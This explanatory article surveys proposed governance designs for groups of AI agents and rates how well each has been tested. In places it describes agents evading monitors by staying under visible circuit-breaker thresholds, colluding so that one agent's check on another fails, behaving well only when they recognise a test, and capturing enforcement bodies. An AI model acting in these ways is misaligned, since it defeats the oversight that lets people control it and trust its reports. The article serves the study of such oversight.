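# Untested designs for governing groups of AI agents: how to weigh them and how to test them

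## What a governance design for AI agents is, and what counts as testing one

A governance design for AI agents specifies who may act in a group of agents, who reviews their actions, which rules apply and what happens when a rule is broken. Researchers published many such designs in 2025 and 2026, mostly for agents built on large language models, and many of the papers report neither working software nor an experiment. People disagree about how much weight to give a design that has neither.

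Suppose a maker of hospital pumps and a firm that moulds plastic casings are bidding jointly for a contract, and each has an AI agent working on the bid. The pump maker's agent shares a confidential file of production costs with the casing firm's agent, which needs some of the figures. Two days later, an agent from the casing firm's subcontractor asks for the file so that it can price the tooling. The casing firm's agent has the file and a good reason to send it, but someone has to decide whether it may.

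*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, calls this kind of leak a data obligation failure. The data reaches another organisation without the duties that came with it, such as the duty to respect a customer's consent or keep a promise of confidentiality. Nobody can take the file back afterwards, and the pump maker can't control what the receiving agent does with it.

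Here, an AI agent is a model that plans and acts through tools over several steps, rather than just answering a prompt in text. Reid and colleagues describe a loop in which the language model plans a step, the software around it turns the plan into an action, and the result goes back to the model, which then plans the next step. A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions affect one another, even if they never exchange messages. For example, if all three agents can open the same project folder, the subcontractor's agent may learn the costs from a spreadsheet that nobody sent it.

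For the cost file, a governance design has to specify whether every agent that holds the file may send it or only the owner's agent may, who must check before it is sent, how far it may be passed on, and what happens to an agent (or its company) that sends it further than allowed. The instruction "do not share confidential material" only vaguely limits how far the file may be passed on, and it doesn't address the other points.

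### Three families of design

A hierarchical design puts authority in tiers. The casing firm's agent passes its request up to a supervising agent, which has a list of who may see what. The supervisor refuses the request, approves it, or refers it to a person at the pump maker. This design needs a shared top authority, which two independent companies don't have until they agree on one. The supervisor will also have a lot to read if every file and message needs approval.

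In a democratic design the agents decide by vote, so the difficulty is deciding who gets a vote. If each agent has one, the company running the most agents has an advantage, and an operator can easily add agents by starting any number of copies from one specification. If each company has one, the pump maker has one vote in three, so the other two companies can outvote it on decisions about its own file unless the rules give the owner a veto.

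A self-organising design has no supervisor and no voting. Order arises from the agents' interactions, and authors often call it emergent. For example, agents stop sending files to those that pass them on too freely, and over many projects a convention about confidential material develops. This design suits small, frequent breaches better than the case of the cost file, because the convention forms in response to leaks, and the pump maker would be harmed by a leak that helped only others.

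Designs can mix the families. For example, agents might vote on the rules and leave a supervisor to apply them. Which designs are feasible also depends on who already governs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations accept a shared set of rules, and open environments with no common authority. The joint bid belongs in the second group. A hierarchy is easy to set up inside one company, but setting one up between two companies requires a contract, and on the open internet no one has the authority to head one.

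### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Governing a group of agents is harder than making each agent safe, but it is necessary because some failures can't be attributed to any single agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures into three types, based on the agents' goals and whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate.

Miscoordination is failure among agents that have the same goal. Hammond and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, as drivers. One learned the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulated scenes before this training and in 31 of 40 afterwards, although each driver was correct by the convention it had learned. The models are several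 generations old, and the researchers expect such failures to become less common as agents get better at communicating, but more capable drivers with no time to talk would face the same conflict. In the joint bid, "confidential" might mean "for our two firms only" to one agent and "for everyone on the project" to the other. The second agent could then share a file that the first meant to keep between the two firms, even though both were trying to keep it confidential.

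Conflict arises among agents whose goals differ but overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome in which at least one party could have done better without another doing worse. They cite an experiment in which Piatti and colleagues set 15 language models to share a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models kept the resource from collapse in only 54% of cases. Loyalty to an owner does not prevent such conflict, because the owners' interests diverge. Two agents that each withhold cost figures to win a better share for their own company can lose a contract that would have paid both companies.

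Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and margins rose where stations had few rivals. Hammond and colleagues put the rise at 28% in markets with two competitors, while Reid and colleagues put it at roughly 36% in markets with two or three. The programs were not language models and could not talk to one another, so they needed only to watch prices for this to happen. Collusion matters for governance designs because many of them have one agent check another, and the check is worthless if the two collude. Hammond and colleagues add that greater capability should reduce miscoordination but may make conflict and collusion worse.

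### Social laws and electronic institutions

Computer scientists worked on these problems long before language models existed. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a building full of mobile robots, each with a different programmer. One person could in principle plan every movement, but no one person will control all the robots, and their number changes. The robots could instead appeal to a central supervisor, or negotiate, whenever two were about to collide, but the appeals might overwhelm the supervisor, or the robots might have to negotiate at every step. The paper proposes a social law, a rule that all the programmers accept in advance. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two meet head-on, and the supervisor has less to do.

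They then proved what such laws guarantee on an idealised grid of *n* by *n* squares. Their first law sends all robots along one fixed loop through every square. Each robot reaches its goal without colliding, in a number of steps that grows at most with *n*². This is very slow, since on a grid of 100 by 100 a robot may need almost 10,000 moves to reach the square just behind it. A second law uses one-way lanes and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. It permits far more direct routes, but it works only for robots that can sense their neighbours.

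Both guarantees depend on the agents obeying the laws. Tennenholtz (1998) later pointed out that obedience is a doubtful assumption when each agent has a different designer, because some laws may then be irrational to follow. The pump maker and the casing firm are in this position.

Research on social laws grew into the field of normative multi-agent systems, in which rules are written explicitly so that software can store, check and revise them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) traces this history and draws from it a distinction that matters for every design discussed here, between regimentation, which makes breaches impossible, and enforcement, which leaves them possible but monitors for them and punishes them. A further layer, meta-governance, covers how the rules change when the system goes wrong. The older field also distinguished rules imposed by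 a designer from norms that spread through repeated interaction, much like the present distinction between hierarchical and self-organising designs.

Electronic institutions turned such rules into running programs. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004) built *AMELI*, a platform that reads a written specification of an institution, such as an auction house, and runs it. The specification sets out the roles, the messages permitted at each stage and the obligations those messages create, such as paying after accepting an offer. All of an outside agent's messages must pass through a program called its "governor". When a buyer in the demonstration market tried to demand zero units at 18 euros, the platform rejected the invalid message before it reached the market, and the governor notified the buyer. By the mid-2000s, a hotel information system in the same tradition was running in ten hotels.

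A governor between the casing firm's agent and the subcontractor's could stop the cost file in the same way, but keeping its contents from leaking would be much harder. AMELI checked messages of a fixed form, whereas language-model agents write free text, and an agent can reveal what a file says in a paraphrase that no check on attachments would catch. Tight control had a drawback even in the older systems. In *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, Aldewereld, Dignum and colleagues (2007) complained that implementations at the time mostly constrained what agents could do, which severely limited their autonomy.

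For present-day agents, the distinction between written and enforced rules is just as useful. Agents receive a written rule in their instructions, and nothing outside the model enforces it. An enforced rule is applied by software outside the model, which either blocks a breach or penalises it, so the term covers both regimentation and enforcement in the older sense. For the cost file, blocking and penalising differ a good deal, since a penalty comes after the leak. A penalty also requires that the agent or its owner have something to lose. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter an agent, which may have no lasting identity.

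Much of this inheritance has gone unused. *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) argues that recent work on groups of language models borrows the vocabulary of multi-agent systems but neglects the content, and so risks solving old problems again. In the older definition, an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes initiative and behaves socially, meaning that it can negotiate, compete and cooperate with others. According to the paper, language models meet the first two conditions but often fail the third, because developers mostly train them individually to respond to users.

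### Six levels of evidence

Published designs range from a paragraph of argument to software with measured results. The scale below sorts them by what their authors or others have shown. It was made for this reference and is not a standard in the field.

| Level | What the published work must contain | Example for the cost file |
|---|---|---|
| Argued | Reasons why some form of governance would help | A case for letting a file's owner decide who sees it |
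| Specified | Roles, rules and consequences in enough detail for another team to build the design without guessing | A list of who may send which files, who approves, and what a leak costs the sender |
| Implemented | Running software, with an account of agents acting under the design | Agents prepare a bid while a program checks each outgoing message |
| Compared with a baseline | Measured outcomes with the design and without it, or against a rival design, over repeated runs | Leaks per hundred bids with the check on and with it off |
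| Replicated by others | The same comparison by a separate team, with a result in the same direction | A second laboratory rebuilds the check and counts again |
| Measured in use | Outcomes from real work, failures included | Companies publish a year's count of leaks and of files wrongly blocked |

An untested design is one published without a running implementation or a comparison against a baseline, which places it at "argued" or "specified". A proof does not raise a design above "specified", because theorems like Shoham and Tennenholtz's establish what happens if every programmer obeys, and for most designs we don't know whether the agents will obey.

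Implementing a design shows that it can run, but not that it makes the agents behave better. One successful demonstration is weak evidence even of reliability, because the same group of agents can produce a different outcome on the next run. The fourth level therefore requires repeated runs. The most informative comparison at that level is a rule-only comparison, which changes a single rule and keeps the agents, their goals and the task fixed. For example, experimenters could test the same bid and the same file with and without the owner's veto. The result is still specific to the model population tested, meaning the model or mix of models used to build the agents.

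The level describes a design and can rise from one paper to the next. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues developed the concepts behind their design in a companion paper. In *Institutional AI* they then tested it in a simulated market, with 90 runs per condition, against two baselines, one with no governance and one with only a written prohibition on collusion. This comparison raises the design to the level "compared with a baseline". They modelled their ungoverned market on an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, but repeating that experiment replicates the collusion without testing the design's effect on it, so it does not raise the design to the fifth level.

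The steps need not come in order. A company may use a design that nobody has compared with anything. Use alone, as in the ten hotels, does not put a design at the top level unless someone also publishes how often the rules failed. A high level also does not mean a good result, since a design that did worse than no governance over a thousand runs would still count as compared with a baseline.

Untested designs also differ from position papers. A position paper argues for a view about what should be done, and it may report new results. La Malfa and colleagues, for example, included their own data in a paper published in the position-paper track of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They sorted about 100 papers on benchmarks and evaluations by the kind of environment the agents worked in, and they found only 22 works that dealt explicitly with agents acting asynchronously, in a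 literature that one count puts above 1,400 articles. A technical paper can also specify a design in full formal detail without reporting an experiment. A rise in the number of position papers therefore does not measure a rise in untested designs.

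## What the published designs propose, and which have been tested

A design can fail a test only if it predicts something. The designs published in 2025 and 2026 vary widely in how much they predict, and the broadest are often the hardest to get specific predictions from.

### A supervised market for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Google DeepMind researchers, starts from the claim that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of less capable agents, which the paper calls a patchwork AGI, rather than in one powerful model. AGI here means an AI system that can do any task humans routinely do. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could have written alone: one coordinates the work, another searches for company filings, another extracts the figures and another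 runs code to find trends.

The argument is partly that the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper, specialised agents and route work among them. Shared communication protocols let these agents find and call one another. A better coordinating agent could then suddenly raise the ability of the whole network, even if no single model had improved. Nobody would have set out to build this more capable system, so it might go unnoticed for a while.

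Tomašev and colleagues propose to contain such a network in a controlled market, where agents buy and sell services, and to surround the market with other safeguards. The design has four layers:

- **Market design:** the rules, prices and barriers inside the market.
- **Baseline agent safety:** minimum standards for each agent, such as resistance to malicious prompts and a reliable way to stop it.
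- **Monitoring and oversight:** people and software that watch for dangerous patterns and can intervene.
- **Regulation:** legal liability, insurance and international agreements.

The authors expect no single layer to hold, and they rely on the layers failing for mostly different reasons.

Most of the new material is in the first layer. Suppose the casing firm's agent from the joint bid wants to work in this market. Its owner first registers it under a cryptographic identity tied to the firm's legal name. The agent also registers a role, which determines the data it can open. Before it takes on a high-stakes task, such as handling another company's costs, it must place a bond in escrow. If it passes the cost file to the subcontractor, and an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the pump maker or to an insurance pool. The market can also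 revoke the agent's credentials and flag its whole history for review. Because access depends on reputation, a bad record limits the work it can get later.

Nested sub-markets would make the leak harder by dividing the market into compartments with firewalls between them. For example, an agent in a compartment for running code could not directly call an agent in a compartment for data access. Its request would have to go through a slow, monitored gateway.

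Circuit breakers deal with problems that spread too fast for people to follow. Software monitors activity for warning signs such as a jump in transactions, one group of agents taking over the computing power, or a burst of new tools. A mild alarm raises the price of transactions or limits how often certain agents can act. A severe alarm pauses all non-essential activity, which resumes once someone has classified the anomaly and contained it if necessary.

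Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold that would trip a circuit breaker, so they recommend triggers that the agents cannot see. An experimenter could test this prediction in a market where faster trading earns more and the breaker trips at 100 transactions a minute, telling only some of the agents the limit. If the prediction is right, only the agents that know the limit will bunch just under it. If the two groups trade at similar rates, the prediction is wrong for the agents tested.

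They also expect careful agents to lose business to careless ones, because safety checks cost money and take time. They propose a safety certificate that would let careful agents charge more. This argument would be wrong, at least for the market tested, if careful agents kept their share of the work without a certificate or lost it despite having one.

The patchwork claim is harder to test. It would be false if a single model reached general ability before any network did. But Tomašev and colleagues would count a network as a patchwork AGI if it routinely solved tasks that no member could solve alone, across "a sufficient breadth" of domains, and they don't say how much breadth is sufficient. They also say there may be no clear moment of arrival, and they accept a weaker version in which people do narrow jobs for the network. Part of their case is also out of date. They note that most models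 could not manage software tasks that take a person three hours. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, put the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). This makes the route through a single model look less remote, though it doesn't refute the patchwork claim.

The paper doesn't specify how large a bond should be, what threshold should trigger a breaker, or what counts as negligence. If an experimenter tried a small bond and leaks continued, a supporter of the design could fairly reply that the bond was too small.

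Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their design is untested. A sealed market would be safest, but the market is only valuable if its agents can affect the outside world, and every channel to that world is also a possible way out. To resolve this tension, they write, they would have "to prototype and evaluate a number of different steerable market designs", beginning with narrow uses. Their conclusion adds that many of the measures are "yet to be fully developed in practice". Another team would have to choose nearly every number in the market to build it, so the design should be rated "argued" despite its detail.

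### A public graph of penalties

In the companion paper to their market experiment, with Pierucci as first author, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues offered their design as an answer to Google DeepMind's call for standards and test environments. The design is much narrower than DeepMind's proposal and concentrates on what happens to an agent after it breaks a rule.

The authors doubt that training or instructions can keep capable agents in line. They argue that a model may acquire goals that nobody gave it and ignore instructions that get in the way. It may also behave well only when it recognises a test. Their design therefore relies on records of what an agent does and on penalties, and does not try to inspect the agent's goals.

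The rules go into a public, machine-readable document called the manifest. Each rule follows a grammar that the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised for human institutions. It states who the rule binds, what they must or must not do, when it applies, and what happens if they break it. A rule for the cost file might read: "An agent that holds another company's file must not forward it without the owner's approval, or else it loses access to shared files for ten days." Without the "or else" clause, Crawford and Ostrom would call this a norm. The paper counts training and prompts as norms because they tell an agent what to do without attaching a formal penalty.

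Two programs apply the manifest. The Oracle checks the agents' action logs and messages for breaches, and the Controller imposes the penalty. A permanent log records each step so that an auditor can check it.

The penalties form the governance graph. Each point on the graph is a state an agent can be in, and determines what the agent may do. Arrows show how an agent can move between states. Each arrow has a trigger, such as a forwarded file, and a cooldown period before it can apply to the same agent again. All agents share one graph, but each has its own position on it.

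In the largest version described, the casing firm's agent starts as "active". When it forwards the file, the Oracle finds the message and the Controller moves the agent to "warning", with closer monitoring. A second breach moves it to "fined", which reduces its income or requires it to put money in escrow. A third moves it to "suspended". An agent can return from "warning" through a voluntary compliance programme, from "fined" by earning credit for helpful behaviour, and from "suspended" through a formal procedure.

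The simplest version has only two states, "active" and "suspended", and its designer has to set about three numbers, compared with eighteen or more for the four-state version. With two states, a small slip brings the same penalty as a deliberate campaign, but a system with many states may be hard for agents to understand and for designers to calibrate. According to the paper, the best graph depends on the setting, and irreversible harm may call for an immediate, all-or-nothing response. The cost file is such a case because an agent on the four-state graph could leak three files before being suspended.

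The theory behind the graph comes from mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out which rules lead self-interested parties to a desired result. Let *u*(*a*) be an agent's payoff when all the agents behave as described by *a*. The institution subtracts a sanction *S*(*a*) for any breach, so the agent's new payoff is:

*u*ᴵ(*a*) = *u*(*a*) − *S*(*a*)

Let Δ*u* be the most that any agent could gain by breaking the rule while everyone else obeys. If the sanction is larger than Δ*u*, an agent that breaks the rule alone ends up worse off. Universal obedience is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. For example, if leaking the file is worth 10 to the casing firm's agent and the sanction is 15, the agent loses 5 by leaking it.

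The calculation assumes that the Oracle catches every breach. If it catches only half of them, the average penalty from a sanction of 15 is 7.5, which is less than the agent gains from the leak, so the sanction would have to exceed 20. The calculation also covers only an agent that breaks the rule alone. Two agents that leak files to each other may both gain more than either could alone, and a sanction set by Δ*u* may be too small to stop them. This is a serious gap, because collusion is one of the authors' main reasons for proposing the graph.

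The theory predicts that breaches should fall steeply once the expected sanction exceeds the gain from a breach. Experimenters who control the payoffs could test this by raising the sanction step by step and measuring the breach rate. If the rate hardly changed, the agents would not be responding to incentives as the theory requires.

The paper also claims that governance graphs scale better than inspecting a group's members. Inspection, it argues, means examining every agent and every pair of agents, and the number of pairs rises from 45 for ten agents to 4,950 for a hundred. A governance graph would need checking only once, whatever the group's size, and only the monitoring would grow, in proportion to the number of agents. The claim would be false if a graph that worked for ten agents failed for a hundred. This could easily happen, since a larger group may have more to gain from collusion,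 which would make the old sanctions too weak. Catching collusion may also require comparing the agents' records with one another, in which case the monitoring would grow with the number of pairs.

Another claim is that the graph works identically for any kind of agent, whether it follows fixed rules or runs on a language model. This is almost certainly true of the software, because the same trigger has the same consequence for any agent. But the agents' behaviour could well differ, since a fine that deters one model may not deter another.

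The authors are least clear about what a sanction takes away from an AI agent. They accept that agents may lack anything like guilt or concern for their reputation, and conclude that deterrence must come entirely from formal penalties. But they don't explain how to fine an agent that has no income, or why a fine would matter to it. In a simulated market, like the one in their test, the experimenter can define a profit for each agent. The authors plan further studies on the spread of fake news and on credit markets. Their proposal to train new models on the behaviour of well-governed agents is still at the "argued" stage.

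### Sixteen institutions from sociology

*Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) considers agents on the open internet, where there is neither the operator that a market needs nor anyone to run a governance graph's Controller. The main example is OpenClaw, an open-source framework that people use to run their own agents. Its users have published more than 10,700 add-on skills in a shared registry. Some 770,000 agents had accounts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, but only about 12% were active during one three-week study.

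Ruan, of the NetX Foundation, borrows a theory from Talcott Parsons, a mid-twentieth-century American sociologist. Parsons held that every lasting society must secure resources (adaptation), choose and pursue common goals (goal attainment), hold its members together and settle their conflicts (integration), and preserve its values (latency). Each of these four functions divides into the same four again, which gives sixteen institutions.

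Several of the institutions would deal with the leaked cost file. One defines who can be a member and verifies identities, so the casing firm's agent can't return under another name. Another enforces the rules with warnings, restrictions, suspension or the loss of a deposit. A court hears the agent's appeal, and a constitution limits what the enforcers can do. At the top, an institution for "ultimate" values checks whether agents' behaviour is drifting from human values and refers any change in those values to people.

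In this design, values should constrain the community's norms, norms should constrain political decisions, and political decisions should constrain the economy. Ruan compares this to heating a house, where a thermostat that uses almost no energy controls a furnace that uses a great deal.

Ruan's plan describes which institutions to build much more clearly than how any of them would work. For example, it calls for enforcers to use graduated sanctions but doesn't specify which breach leads to which sanction. Ruan acknowledges that agents may try to get around the institutions and leaves the defences to mechanism design.

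To show what is currently missing, Ruan scored OpenClaw on the sixteen institutions, asking four yes-or-no questions about each one: whether it had infrastructure, was operating, coordinated with the others, and rested on stated values. OpenClaw earned 12 of 64 points (19%), with nine for infrastructure, three for operation, and none for coordination or values. A stricter reading gave 11 points and a more generous one gave 19 points. Two raters mostly agreed (Cohen's kappa was 0.82, where 1 means perfect agreement).

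The scores still depend on judgement. In one passage Ruan gives OpenClaw's legislative institution no points, because discussion forums are not dedicated to governance, but in the table of results he gives it one point for a voting project called MoltDAO. More importantly, the exercise counts institutions without measuring what they do. The low score shows that OpenClaw lacks most of what the theory calls for, but not that its agents would behave better if it had more of those institutions.

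Ruan describes the mapping from Parsons to AI agents as "not a falsifiable empirical claim", but names findings that would weaken the case for all sixteen institutions. One is an agent society that stays cooperative and aligned with human values with fewer than eight of the institutions. Another is the long-term stability, in several independent societies, of a system that lacks one of the four functions. These commitments are useful but incomplete. Ruan does not define the "baseline thresholds" that cooperation and alignment have to stay above, and sets no time limit, so a supporter could always say that a stable society will collapse later.

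Ruan argues that companies will not write constitutions for agents, or build services that monitor the agents' values, because this work brings in no direct revenue. This prediction is easier to check. It would be wrong if several companies built and sold such services without a legal requirement or public funding.

Ruan also warns that half-built systems can be worse than none. Enforcement without a court, for example, would exclude agents that have no way to appeal. Stated this way, the warning is true almost by definition, but we could test whether groups with penalties but no appeals cooperate less than groups with neither. Ruan calls the need for all sixteen institutions a design recommendation, "not an empirically validated law", and the design as a whole is at the "argued" level.

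### Designs with working software

Malomgré and Simoens (2026) released the code for the design they propose in *The Alignment Flywheel*. Any agent can be the Proposer, which drafts an action or a plan. A Safety Oracle scores the draft before any agent acts on it. The system can therefore stop the cost file from leaving, whereas the governance graph's Oracle checks the logs for breaches.

The Safety Oracle returns a score and a measure of its own uncertainty. The surrounding system adds a second measure, which is high when auditors have examined few similar cases. An enforcement layer uses all three to allow the action, block it, ask for a revision or send it for review.

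Five teams of people, agents or both keep the Oracle up to date. The red team searches for unsafe actions that the Oracle would pass, and the blue team monitors the system in use. The verification team compares suspected failures with the written norms, the triage team decides which to fix first, and the refinement team prepares the fix. The teams change the Oracle and the records around it, but not the Proposer. The design's main attraction is that a small patch is quicker to check and easier to reverse than a retrained model.

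Malomgré and Simoens ran two demonstrations. In one, an assistant drafted replies to patients, and the system judged the same 15 cases three times. It sent nine for review at first, six after one patch and none after a second. The patches resolved the cases they were made for, but the demonstration did not test them on new ones. The Oracle was also a simple stand-in rather than a medical system.

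The other demonstration started from a learned map of safe and unsafe positions in a three-dimensional space. The map wrongly marked 4,927 cells as acceptable and correctly marked 783. Twelve rounds of patches corrected all the errors and preserved the 783 correct cells, whereas a simpler way of choosing patches had not finished after 25 rounds. The demonstration compared two patching methods and involved no agents, so the design counts as "implemented". The paper presents the work as a demonstration that the architecture runs and does not claim that it is ready for clinical use.

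*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) compares a design called Cognitive Core with alternatives. The system divides a decision into nine kinds of step, such as gathering evidence, checking it against rules and challenging a conclusion. One of the steps assigns the case to one of four tiers. Two tiers let the decision go ahead, one of them with a spot check, and the other two hold it for a person to review.

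The test consisted of 11 appeals against a health insurer's refusal to authorise treatment. Seck reports that Cognitive Core decided 10 correctly, against six for ReAct and five for Plan-and-Solve, two standard ways of prompting a language model to work through a task. Seck puts more weight on the fact that Cognitive Core sent its one error to a person, while the other two systems flagged none of theirs for review.

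The evidence for Cognitive Core is thin. The summary of the results describes two cases that it got wrong, which appears inconsistent with 10 correct answers out of 11. A system that sent every case to a person would also let no errors through, so we need to know how many correct decisions Cognitive Core held up. The test covered the steps of a single decision, whereas the joint bid involves agents with different owners. If each case counts as a run, Cognitive Core barely qualifies as "compared with a baseline".

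### Votes, and Beer's Viable System Model

Two projects in Ruan's survey of agent software use voting. In MoltDAO, people and AI agents can both submit proposals and vote on them. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, runs its voting rules as code on a blockchain. MoltDAO weights votes by holdings of USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar, so in the joint bid the richest company could outvote the other two. MoltDAO runs on a test network, and Ruan describes it as a hackathon-stage project without sustained governance.

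The other project is the SubDAO of Virtuals Protocol, a platform on which agents trade services. It combines deposits, delegated votes, validators and penalties. Ruan considers it the only part of the infrastructure surveyed that connects the agent economy to both political decisions and the community. This judgement concerns its architecture, not whether the votes lead to good decisions. Both projects are at least "specified", because code fully specifies a voting rule. An account of agents governing themselves under either system would raise that system to "implemented".

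Ruan's own plan would add protections against domination by the rich. One is quadratic voting, in which the cost rises with the square of the number of votes, so ten votes on one proposal cost a hundred times as much as one. Another is conviction voting, which gives more weight to preferences a voter has held for a long time. Ruan warns that both methods have run into trouble in practice. Ruan also proposes delays before constitutional changes take effect and a right for dissenters to leave.

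The Viable System Model of Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, would suit a hierarchical design. Beer described an organisation as a set of operating units with further functions for coordination, control, looking ahead and policy, and he repeated this structure at every level. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) discusses the model in its chapter on defining AGI. The paper's research questions are about how today's AI products developed and which development programmes might come next, not who may act in a group of agents or what follows a breach, so it has no level in the table below.

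### The status of each design

The eight entries are not a representative sample, so their proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. Where a design was tested, its own designers ran the test. None of the designs is entirely self-organising. Google DeepMind's market comes closest because it relies partly on prices and reputations, but it also has central overseers who can stop all trading. The levels for the two voting projects are based on Ruan's description.

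| Design | Family | Evidence level | Who ran any test | Independent tester? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised market, Tomašev and colleagues | Mixed: self-organising market under hierarchical oversight | Argued | Nobody | No test |
| Governance graph, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Hierarchical | Compared with a baseline | The designers | No |
| Sixteen institutions, Ruan | Mixed: hierarchical, with voting | Argued | Nobody; Ruan scored an existing system | No test |
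| Alignment Flywheel, Malomgré and Simoens | Hierarchical | Implemented, code released | The designers | No |
| Cognitive Core, Seck | Hierarchical | Compared with a baseline, on 11 cases | The designer | No |
| MoltDAO, as described by Ruan | Democratic, votes weighted by money | Specified, with software on a test network | No test described | No test described |
| Virtuals SubDAO, as described by Ruan | Democratic, with deposits and delegated votes | Specified, with software | No test described | No test described |
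| Viable System Model, Fletcher and Vu Khan | Hierarchical, if applied to agents | None assigned | Not applicable | Not applicable |

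## The case for publishing designs before they can be tested

Google DeepMind's market and Ruan's sixteen institutions are untested, as their authors acknowledge. Supporters of publishing such designs argue that a design can be useful before anyone knows whether it works. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*. They write that researchers need shared categories for the ways groups of language models fail, because they can't otherwise recognise those failures, let alone measure or regulate them. They describe their paper as a conceptual map and promise proofs and experiments in later papers.

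### Starting before the systems exist

No market yet exists in which millions of agents from thousands of companies trade with one another, so nobody can collect data on one. By the time one does, companies will have chosen their protocols and signed their contracts, and changing the rules will be expensive. For example, the pump maker can only trace a leak of its cost file if every agent that handled the file has an identity tied to a legal owner. Requiring such identities is much easier before agents start trading than afterwards.

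The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* of September 2026 favours early action. The memo, which came out of a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warns that current risk-management frameworks are not equipped for interactions between agents from different organisations. The foundation recommends standard agent identities, registries of models, automated containment, and liability and insurance rules. It also asks for test environments where agents meet other systems, so it does not treat early action as a substitute for testing.

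It is often too early to test a full system, but its parts can usually be tested now. The summary of Google DeepMind's proposal lists 27 mechanisms, and several need only a handful of agents to test. One is a fee for cluttering a shared database, on the reasoning that redundant entries make everyone's searches slower and less accurate. An agent would pay a lot to add text that is 95% redundant with existing entries, and little to add new, verifiable information. An experimenter could give the same agents the same tasks with and without the fee, and measure how often their searches find the right entry. The test might show that the fee works, or that agents learn to reword old material until it looks new.

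Testing the parts would leave some questions open. Google DeepMind's authors rely on four layers of protection failing for mostly different reasons, and testing each layer alone can't show whether they do. They also worry that powerful people, or a highly capable network of agents, could capture the central bodies that enforce the rules. An experiment with today's agents would reveal little about an attempt by a far more capable network. The argument from timing is therefore a good reason to publish the design for the whole market without a test, but it doesn't explain why nobody has tested the fee.

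### Giving experimenters something to vary

An experimenter who knows that agents collude still has to decide what to change. A written design can help with this, as the condition that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set for deterring collusion shows:

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*

Here Δ*π* is the extra profit a firm makes in each round by colluding rather than competing, *p* is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty within the monitoring period, and *S* is the expected loss from that penalty. An experimenter can vary each one separately.

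Writing the condition down also lets other people find faults in it. For example, it counts profit per round, but the monitoring period may last several rounds. A firm that collects 10 a round for five rounds before the monitor reacts has gained 50, so an expected penalty of 10 would not deter it. Readers can spot this problem without running an experiment, but they could not check a general recommendation to "deter collusion" in this way.

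An experimenter can also change one entry in the manifest without changing the agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues recommend using the smallest set of states and penalties that works, partly so that researchers can trace a difference between two runs to a known change in the manifest.

However, a design may direct experimenters to the wrong variables. Bisconti and colleagues expected three things to determine when a group of models becomes unstable: who communicates with whom, how far the agents' reasoning is hidden, and how far their goals drift apart. They also proposed measures, such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents. The next month, members of the same group published an experiment with two firms in a market. Its variables came mostly from economics, and its main measures were how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. The proposed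 error measure would have been meaningless there, since an error made by one of two agents has already reached half of them.

The argument is therefore strongest for designs that are already close to an experiment. An experimenter could also vary Ruan's sixteen institutions, but testing every combination of present and absent institutions would require 65,536 conditions, and Ruan doesn't say which to try first.

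### Precedents from human institutions

People have often had to argue for institutions before trying them. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended the United States constitution in *The Federalist* in 1787 and 1788, before the government it described existed. They could not have run a trial first, and demanding data would have favoured the existing arrangements, which also had problems.

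But the framers had experience to draw on, since the states already had constitutions and the confederation had been running for years. Their arguments also missed a fault that they would have found quickly by acting out an election between two disciplined parties. Each elector cast two votes for president, and the runner-up became vice-president. In 1800 the winning party's electors all voted for both of its candidates, so Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr tied with 73 votes each. The House of Representatives needed 36 ballots to choose between them, and an amendment in 1804 separated the two offices on the ballot.

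Trials are far easier to run with AI agents than with people. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran a simulated market 90 times under each of three sets of rules, which no country could do with three constitutions. The precedent therefore supports arguing for an institution when it can't be tested, and that happens less often with agents than with people.

Human institutions can still provide good ideas for designs. The Cooperative AI Foundation looks to financial markets, autonomous vehicles and legal systems for lessons, and all three have records of past failures. How much of that evidence applies to AI agents depends on whether they resemble people or companies in the relevant respect, such as having something to lose.

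### The low cost of writing

Writing a design is cheap compared with building it. A lawyer or sociologist can describe how a court for agents should work without hiring engineers, and critics can find mistakes before anyone pays for the software. If ten people write designs and one is worth building, the other nine have cost little.

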